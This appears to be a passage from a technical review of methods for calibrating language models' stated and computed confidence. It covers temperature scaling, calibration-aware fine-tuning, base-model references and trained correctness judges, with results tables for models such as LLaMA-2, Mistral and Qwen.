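The PPO-M loss also works with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the tilting formula, so that an answer's reward is, up to a constant, β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Leng and colleagues added the confidence comparisons to the DPO loss and fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. Its ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA, but rose slightly on SciQ.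 This time AUROC also improved, from an average of 0.553 to 0.609 without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the drop in ECE came from the additional preference data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 0.116 on CommonsenseQA.

### Repairing a model after preference training

Many users of open-weight models have only the finished chat model and cannot rerun its reinforcement learning, so Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration after that training. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), uses the logarithmic score to train the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, raising the probability it assigns to the correct letter. They used QLoRA on two graphics cards and tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose models with notably poor calibration and excluded Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent.

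They distinguish models that can be calibrated without losing accuracy from models that cannot. The threshold is the highest accuracy that a model with zero ECE can reach. They argue that fine-tuning can remove the calibration error of models below this threshold without reducing their accuracy, and that preference-trained models are usually below it. Models with accuracy above the threshold must retain some calibration error. For these models they developed a second method, regularized CFT (RCFT), which also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. In each round, RCFT sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

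The table compares both methods with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one fitted constant. The last three columns are for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not in the training data.

| Model | Original ECE | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | ARC, original | ARC, temperature scaling | ARC, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
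| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On questions like those in training, CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and raised accuracy by one to four points. Its lead over temperature scaling was less consistent on ARC-Challenge, where it was clearly better for two models and no better for the other two. Xiao and colleagues also computed a version of ECE that covers the probabilities of all four options. On that measure, temperature scaling beat CFT for every model, even on questions like those in training.

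The dividing line makes more sense as a description of what fine-tuning does in practice than as a mathematical limit, since any model can keep its answers and reach zero ECE by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. RCFT raised Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B's accuracy from 62% to 83% on questions like those in training, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the training sets, and fitting a training set too closely is known to cause overconfidence. Training on questions and answers without the calibration penalty gave about 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone gave almost perfect ECE but 25% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

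CFT left the models' conversational quality roughly unchanged. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models' responses after CFT won between 46% and 62% of direct comparisons with the original models' responses. All the calibration tests used the probabilities the models assigned to answer letters, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

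## Rescaling a model's probabilities without changing its weights

Temperature scaling is the least compute-intensive way to reduce overconfidence. It adjusts the probabilities a model computes without changing the weights. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it sometimes matched fine-tuning, so a method that changes the weights is worth the extra compute only if it works better than temperature scaling.

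### How temperature scaling works

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by the same positive number *T* before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. Higher temperatures make them more equal, and lower ones move the top option's probability towards 100%. The option with the largest logit remains the most probable, so the model's chosen answer and its accuracy stay the same.

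Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to one of two options. The odds are 19 to 1, and the logits differ by log 19, or 2.94. At a temperature of *T* = 2, the difference halves to 1.47, the odds become √19 (about 4.4) to 1, and the probability falls to 81%. A probability of 60% falls only to 55%.

To choose *T*, developers take questions with known answers that they held out of training, and find the value that gives the best logarithmic score. This took Guo and colleagues a fraction of a second. On one image classifier with 100 categories, adjusting *T* reduced ECE from the original 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fitted a matrix of numbers raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, because it fitted the held-out examples too closely. All these methods assume that later questions will resemble the held-out ones.

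Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early test on a chat model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that their model was badly miscalibrated after RLHF, and that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

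For example, suppose a calibrated base model gives its top answer 60% on one two-option question and 80% on another, and reward training adds 2 to the logit difference on both. The probabilities rise to 92% and 97%. A temperature of 5.9 returns the first to 60% but lowers the second to 64%, well below its original 80%.

### What one temperature cannot change

With two options, a larger logit difference means higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, or the AUROC. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of Gemma-31B, while AUROC barely changed for either Gemma-31B or Qwen2.5-72B.

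With more than two options, rescaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its top answer 60% on one question and divides the rest equally among three others. On a second question, it splits its probability 55% to 45% between two answers. At *T* = 2, its confidence drops to 41% on the first question and 53% on the second, so their order reverses. Nothing in the method makes such reversals favor correct answers.

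A low ECE after scaling can also hide a useless confidence signal. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), scaling cut one model's ECE on a social-science task from 0.466 to 0.105. On several tasks of this kind, the best temperature was the highest the researchers allowed, which made the probabilities nearly equal. Temperature scaling does this when a model's confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right.

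Temperature can do more when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, because rescaling each token's probabilities changes which answers the model produces and how often they agree. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) grouped free-form answers by meaning and found that a single fitted temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The single temperature also did better than more complicated methods that work on individual tokens.

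### Confidence written as text

A percentage that the model writes in its answer is text, so temperature scaling doesn't act on it directly. If the model always writes its most probable token, the number stays the same at any temperature. If it samples its tokens, a higher temperature makes the number more random without making it more accurate. Temperature scaling doesn't act directly on confident wording either. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that at the maximum temperature, models still preferred phrases that strengthen a claim to phrases that weaken it.

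Researchers can instead rescale the number after the model has written it. This requires converting the stated confidence *s* back into a logit, as *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Treating 95% and 5% as if they were logits would turn the 95% into 71% before any temperature had been applied. For a single stated confidence, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the correct formula as

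$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function.

Temperature scaling cannot change a stated confidence of 100%, because that corresponds to an infinite logit. It also cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. LLaMA-2-70B solved 43% of its math problems, but nearly all its stated confidences were above 90%, so even an extreme temperature would have left it about 7 points overconfident. Platt scaling, an older method that both scales the logit and adds a constant to it, can move a confidence from above 50% to below it.

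*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* applied the formula to a model trained with rewards for correct answers, to test whether it would improve decisions about when to decline a question. The paper concludes that better calibration doesn't necessarily improve these decisions, because they depend on how well confidence ranks the answers.

### A temperature for each task

A temperature that suits one task may not suit another, and a new task may have no labelled answers for fitting a new temperature. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small neural network to predict the temperature from the questions alone. The network takes the language model's internal representation of each question and outputs a positive number. The temperature for the task is the average of these numbers over a set of questions.

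Training the network requires labelled answers, but from other tasks. Shen and colleagues chose its parameters to maximize the probability of the correct answers after scaling, with a mild penalty for temperatures far from 1. On MMLU, they trained on 56 of the 57 subjects and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every subject. They also used 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench and six reading-comprehension datasets from MRQA with free-form answers. For the free-form answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and rescaled the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

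| Average ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | BIG-bench | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.127 |
| One temperature fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the test task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

The shared temperature in the second row removes most of the error that the best of these methods removes on MMLU and BIG-bench. Thermometer adds a clear improvement on MMLU, where the subjects have similar formats, but none on BIG-bench and little on MRQA. It lowered ECE in all 57 MMLU subjects and slowed the model by only about 0.5%. But fitting a temperature in the ordinary way worked better once a subject had about 30 labelled questions, so Thermometer is mainly useful when almost none are available.

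Shen and colleagues also applied the temperatures predicted for Llama-2-7B-Chat to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat models, and calibration on MMLU improved at both sizes. They plot the results by subject without giving an average, and they did not train a Thermometer on the 70-billion-parameter model. The test measured the probabilities of answer letters, so it doesn't show that the percentages LLaMA-2-70B writes out would improve.

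### A temperature for each token

Most tokens in a written answer are routine and only a few state facts, so a single temperature fitted to all of them may correct the important ones too little. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a layer to the model to predict a separate temperature for each token. They trained this layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, so the method needs no labelled questions from the target task.

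Their training loss depends on whether the model's most probable token matches the reference answer's. If it does, the loss rewards a high probability for that token. If it doesn't, the loss pushes the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary towards equality. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ECE of 0.125 with this loss, compared with 0.226 with the ordinary logarithmic loss. But the loss isn't a proper scoring rule, and the confidence it favors depends on how much weight the researchers give to the second case. More weight helped on MMLU but hurt on TriviaQA, so the setting they chose may not suit other tasks.

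The table shows their results for two LLaMA 2 chat models. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracy, shows the Brier score each would get by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model and questions | ECE, original | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive | Brier, adaptive | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
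| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| 13B, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.233 |

Adaptive scaling had the lowest ECE in every row, but its Brier scores were less impressive. On TruthfulQA, both models still had worse Brier scores than a constant confidence would have given. On TriviaQA, a single temperature gave the 13B model a better Brier score (0.185) than adaptive scaling did, with a nearly identical ECE.

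The single temperature was also a weak baseline here because Xie and colleagues fitted it to the Alpaca text. It lowered the 7B model's ECE on MMLU by only 0.028, whereas Shen and colleagues lowered it by 0.141 with a temperature fitted to exam questions from other subjects. The two groups average ECE differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the choice of fitting data matters at least as much as the number of temperatures. Xie and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

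### The base model as a substitute for labels

An open-weight chat model's base model is often available to download too. Since the base model is usually better calibrated, its probabilities can replace labelled answers when fitting a temperature for the chat model. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first ran both models on unlabelled questions and chose the temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This made the chat model underconfident.

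The problem came from questions where the two models chose different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 70% while the chat model gives B 95%. The base model's probability for B is only 30%, but no temperature can bring the chat model's below 50%. An infinite temperature gives the closest match, so every such question pushes *T* upwards. The base model's 70% is also an estimate for A, so it isn't a good guide to how often the chat model is right. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

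The method was tested on several models with around 70 billion parameters. The tests used multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA and multiple-choice math word problems from MathQA. For TruthfulQA, the models wrote free-form answers and then judged whether those answers were correct.

| Model and questions | ECE, original | ECE, DACA | ECE, temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
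| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MathQA | 0.307 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.170 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.175 | not reported |

On multiple-choice questions, DACA matched a temperature fitted on labelled answers, although on MMLU that temperature was fitted with only a small set of questions per subject. This is the best evidence that rescaling works at the size of LLaMA-2-70B, although the models tested are newer. The large drop in ECE on TruthfulQA is misleading, because the Brier scores after scaling were 0.278 for Llama 3 and 0.277 for Qwen2.5, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by putting 50% on every answer.

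It is a little surprising that DACA works so well, since questions on which the two models agree are probably easier than average. The base model is likely to be underconfident on them, which would make the fitted temperature too high. But the chat model is probably less accurate on the questions left out, and omitting them would make the temperature too low. These errors may partly cancel.

The base model can come from a different family. Using Gemma-3-12B as the reference, Luo and colleagues cut GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. They also report that accuracy rose after scaling among answers above a given confidence threshold. Most of that gain probably comes from fewer answers passing the threshold, and setting a higher threshold for the original model could have much the same effect.

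For free-form answers, *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model more directly. In one version, the base model computes the probability of the chat model's answer. In another, a small learned function converts the chat model's internal state into a form that the base model's output layer can process, so the base model doesn't have to run in full. The Qwen3 results in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* showed that confidence from the base model works poorly for models that reason at length.

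Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, asked when a calibrated reference is guaranteed to improve a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether an investment will double in value, giving a 10% chance in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, while a calibrated reference always gives 50%. Because the reference is calibrated, investments must double in half of all cases, but the model's predictions average only 40%. The smallest correction that removes this contradiction raises them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two groups, as long as they average 50%.

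Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An improvement is guaranteed exactly when the two models' predictions could not both be calibrated. Their method finds the smallest correction that makes the predictions compatible with the reference model's. It learns the correction from unlabelled questions and doesn't need the reference model afterwards. The guarantee weakens if the reference model is miscalibrated.

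They tested the method on three chat models of about 8 billion parameters, with each model's base version as the reference.

| Model and questions | ECE, original | ECE, temperature fitted on labels | ECE, DACA | ECE, Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
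| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

The new method had the lowest ECE in three of the six comparisons, but the temperature fitted on labels had the lowest Brier score in four, and the two methods were nearly tied on that score in a fifth. Kong and colleagues attribute the weak results for Llama 3.1 to its base model, which gave low confidence to unusually many answers and so provided poorer information. The new method needs more computation as the number of possible answers grows, so it suits multiple-choice questions but may be infeasible for open-ended ones.

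## Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on its own graded answers

Rescaling barely changes how a model's answers rank by confidence, so it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning can change the ranking. The usual method is to have a model answer many questions, grade its answers, and train it to predict the grades. Researchers have tried this on LLaMA-2, though only on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Their results are the most direct evidence on the question Groot and Valdenegro-Toro left open.

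### The first model trained to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. GPT-3's weights are not public, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They created a test called CalibratedMath, which has 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, and trained the model on about 10,000 additions and subtractions.

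Training a model to write "30%" as its confidence requires examples labeled 30%, but a single answer is either right or wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 solved 30% of the problems of one type, all its answers to them were labeled 30%. They acknowledge that this produces some bad labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

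They also trained a version that needs no target number. It is given the question and answer followed by "True/false:" and learns from the grades whether "True" should come next. The probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence in the answer.

The table gives their results on two kinds of problem that were not in the training data: problems with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and multiplication and division problems. The calibration error is like ECE, but with the same number of answers in every bin. The last row shows the result of giving every answer the same confidence, using the value that scored best in training.

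| GPT-3, trained on addition and subtraction | Brier, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant confidence | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

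Written confidence was the best method on one test and the worst on the other. Giving every answer a confidence equal to GPT-3's actual accuracy on that test would have produced Brier scores of about 0.244 on the first test and 0.146 on the second. Written confidence scored slightly better than this baseline on the first test and worse on the second. The experiment showed that a model can learn to write useful confidence numbers, but not that they stay accurate on unfamiliar problems.

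### Training LLaMA-2 to judge its answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, took up the true-or-false version and applied it to open-weight models. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the chat version of each. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and some mathematics.
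2. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. For multiple choice this only requires comparing letters. For open-ended answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo compares the model's answer with the reference answer.
3. A copy of the model learns to predict the mark from the question and the answer.
4. A temperature fitted on 2,000 held-out examples corrects the resulting probabilities.

The automatic grades contain errors. On five MMLU subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of the model's accuracy differed from the human graders' estimate by 8.7 points on average. GPT-4's estimate was closer, at 4.5 points, but Kapoor and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheaper. Checking whether the model's answer contained the reference answer gave an estimate that was off by 16.8 points.

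They compared three ways of doing step 3. The simplest, a probe, leaves the language model frozen and trains a small separate network on the numbers in the model's last layer. The LoRA version trains the same small network but also adds low-rank matrices to the language model, so that the numbers in the last layer can change too. LoRA + Prompt drops the small network. Instead, they ask the language model whether the answer is correct, with the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and use LoRA to train it to choose the right one.

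If the probe had done as well as the other trained methods, the last layer would already have contained the information needed to estimate uncertainty, in a form a small network could read. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice MMLU questions. But on open-ended questions, where the model has to answer without seeing any options, good results required changing the language model itself, and LoRA + Prompt worked best.

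On open-ended questions, the untrained method of measuring agreement among ten sampled answers gave well-calibrated confidence estimates but was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the untrained model for a percentage separated them about as well as the weaker trained versions did, but its percentages were poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Kapoor and colleagues also prompted newer and stronger models, including some from the LLaMA-3 family, and none matched the AUROC of their weakest fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B.

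Each training run used LoRA at rank 8 with the frozen weights compressed to 8 bits, and took one to three GPU-days on 48 GB cards. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000, and returns diminished after about 5,000.

### The penalty for drifting

Training a large model on yes-or-no grades can distort it, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original. With *c* for the predicted probability that an answer is correct and *y* for its grade (1 or 0), the standard loss for a prediction of this kind, plus the penalty, is

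$$-y\log c-(1-y)\log(1-c)+\kappa\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_0\,\|\,p).$$

The first two terms are the logarithmic score, which is proper. The last compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, *p*₀, with those of the fine-tuned one, *p*, and κ sets its weight. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_0\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_0+p).$$

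The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each model's predictions are from the average of the two. Kapoor and colleagues also tried the ordinary KL divergence in both directions, but neither worked as well.

Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%. Without the penalty, the confidence estimates ranked the answers about as well but were far from the actual accuracy, probably because of overfitting to the training examples.

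An AUROC of 71.6% is a clear improvement on the prompted models described earlier, many of which scored close to 50%. But given one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge still ranks the incorrect one higher more than a quarter of the time.

### Transfer to other questions

A judge is useful only if it works on questions outside its training set. Kapoor and colleagues' training data had almost no social science, but LoRA + Prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest. It also transferred between formats. When trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, it beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. Transfer in this direction was harder than the reverse, and a probe trained on multiple-choice questions didn't transfer to open-ended ones.

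They also tested the models on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer. The fine-tuned models assigned lower confidence to the unanswerable questions than the models without fine-tuning did, and were calibrated on the answerable ones.

The hardest test was programming, which the training data did not include. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy LeetCode problems, and the judge had to predict which would pass the test cases.

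| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained judge | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, untrained judge | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

AUROC rose for all three models, but ECE got worse for two of them. The AUROC of 0.800 for LLaMA-2 7B is weak evidence because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%). Its ECE is more informative. To produce that ECE, the judge must have given the solutions an average confidence of about 50%, even though almost all of them failed.

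Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". After training on trivia, the models could predict fairly well which mathematics, story-completion and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those new tasks. Ranking seems to transfer more easily than calibration, perhaps because signs of difficulty can be similar across tasks even when the accuracy that goes with them is different. Someone who moves a trained judge to a new task will probably need to refit its temperature.

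### What the judge learns

A judge could predict grades by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, or by checking whether the answer fits the question. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and grades but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one. The answers were then unrelated to the grades, so the judge could learn only from the questions.

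It did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers. So much of what the judge does, though not all, is recognize hard questions. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate model) also matched the probes on LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, so a probe that reads the inside of LLaMA-2 may be picking up little more than what the question and answer are about.

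Kapoor and colleagues then trained models to judge each other's answers. Mistral 7B distinguished LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

### Do models know more about themselves than others do?

This result bears on a common assumption behind asking a model for its confidence, that the model has some private access to what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this assumption with two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's.

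The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues' judge is given the answer, so a judge with more factual knowledge can spot an error without any information about the model that made it, and Mistral 7B is a stronger model than LLaMA-2 7B. A P(IK) predictor is given only the question, so knowledge of the right answer helps it much less. Mistral's success shows that its extra knowledge helped more than any private access LLaMA-2 had, but doesn't rule out that LLaMA-2 had some.

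Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct. When the judge saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, as one would expect of the stronger model. When the judge saw only the question, the two were about equally good. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen reached 78.2%.

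The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would be right about 78% of the time. If neither model could do better than that, their equal scores are little evidence for or against private access.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for private knowledge. Models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A judge that only predicts its own success will therefore usually be right about another model too, which could hide any private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on each model's internal state after it read the question, then tested them on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

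On the selected factual questions, a probe on the model's own internal state beat a probe on the other model's in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics there was no advantage. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas a difficult calculation is difficult for all models. The advantage is real but small, and the selection exaggerates its practical value because it keeps only questions on which the other model's own knowledge is misleading. On the full set of questions, the advantage mostly disappeared.

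Research on other kinds of self-knowledge is also divided. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior, such as whether they would give in to pushback, with what they did. The correlation was 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, and 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior better than explanations written by other models. Neither paper tested whether models know which of their answers are correct.

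Because a model has no large advantage in judging its own answers, a different model can be used to estimate confidence in them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers pooled from eight models, including Llama3-70B. They compared its judgments of Llama3-70B's answers with the probability that Llama3-70B, without extra training, gave to "yes" when asked whether those answers were correct.

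| Judge of Llama3-70B's answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, untrained | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' answers | 0.025 | 0.849 |

A trained judge about a ninth of the size was far better on both measures. It also judged Qwen3-8B's answers better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The judge's accuracy fell when it saw only the chosen letter instead of the full response, and fell further when it saw only the question, so the wording of a response carried information about whether it was right.

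When the researchers tested the MMLU-trained judge on TriviaQA, its ranking again transferred better than its calibration. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a judge trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

### Whether people use the numbers

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether better confidence estimates help people. They recruited 181 participants, about 20 for each version of the experiment, to answer 60 MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Most participants saw the model's answer with a confidence score, which came from the untrained model, a fine-tuned judge or a random number generator, depending on the version.

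Participants followed the model more often when the fine-tuned judge's confidence was high than when it was low. They mostly ignored the random numbers. The untrained model's confidences were too tightly clustered to give them much guidance. One participant wrote that anything below 50% "made me very skeptical."

Confidence scores did little for average accuracy and helped the weakest participants most. Whether participants had the model's help at all made the largest difference. The design may understate the benefit of the scores, because participants learned after each question whether they had been right and could work out for themselves how far to trust the model. Small effects would also have been hard to detect with so few people in each group.

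### What this leaves open for LLaMA-2-70B

Kapoor and colleagues did not fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their method could be applied to it, since LoRA works at that size and 1,000 graded answers are easy to collect. The results with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B make success likely, but no experiment described here has tested it.

A more basic limitation is that answering and judging use two sets of weights. The original model writes the answer, then the fine-tuned copy reads it and produces a probability. With LoRA this means switching an adapter on and off, which needs little memory but requires an extra pass through the model. The answers also stay the same. If LLaMA-2-70B writes "Confidence: 95%" under a wrong sum, it will still do so, and the better estimate will appear only if the software around the model displays it. Kapoor and colleagues describe building a single model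 that does both jobs as a goal for future work.

### Teaching the model to write its own estimate

Putting the confidence into the answer brings back Lin and colleagues' problem of finding a target number for each example. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, get the number by sampling. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times, and the share of samples that agree on an answer becomes its raw score.
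2. A calibration function, fitted to the correct answers, turns each raw score into a probability. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 70% of the time, it maps 90% to 70%.
3. The researchers attach one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", to the model's own answers and fine-tune it on the result.

The compute-heavy sampling happens only during preparation. Afterwards, the model writes an answer and a phrase in a single response. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the same model only prompted for a phrase, and with a method that draws 20 samples for every new question and groups them by meaning. SocialIQA contains questions about everyday social situations.

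| Model and questions | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

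The trained models had the highest AUROC in every row and needed only a twentieth of the sampling, but they gave fewer correct answers than the prompted models. Losing 8 points on MMLU is a lot to accept for a confidence label, although Hager and colleagues describe the losses as small.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from the training data. The model needs examples of its own wrong answers to learn when to write "very low confidence", but training on wrong answers makes it more likely to produce them. In a separate experiment with the smaller T5-Large, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Hager and colleagues therefore allowed at most one wrong answer per question in the main experiments.

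The method also needs questions that the model hasn't been trained on. With FLAN-T5, whose training data included the calibration questions, ordinary token probabilities did slightly better than the learned phrases. Hager and colleagues don't report ECE because a phrase has no exact numerical value. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### A loss that needs only right and wrong

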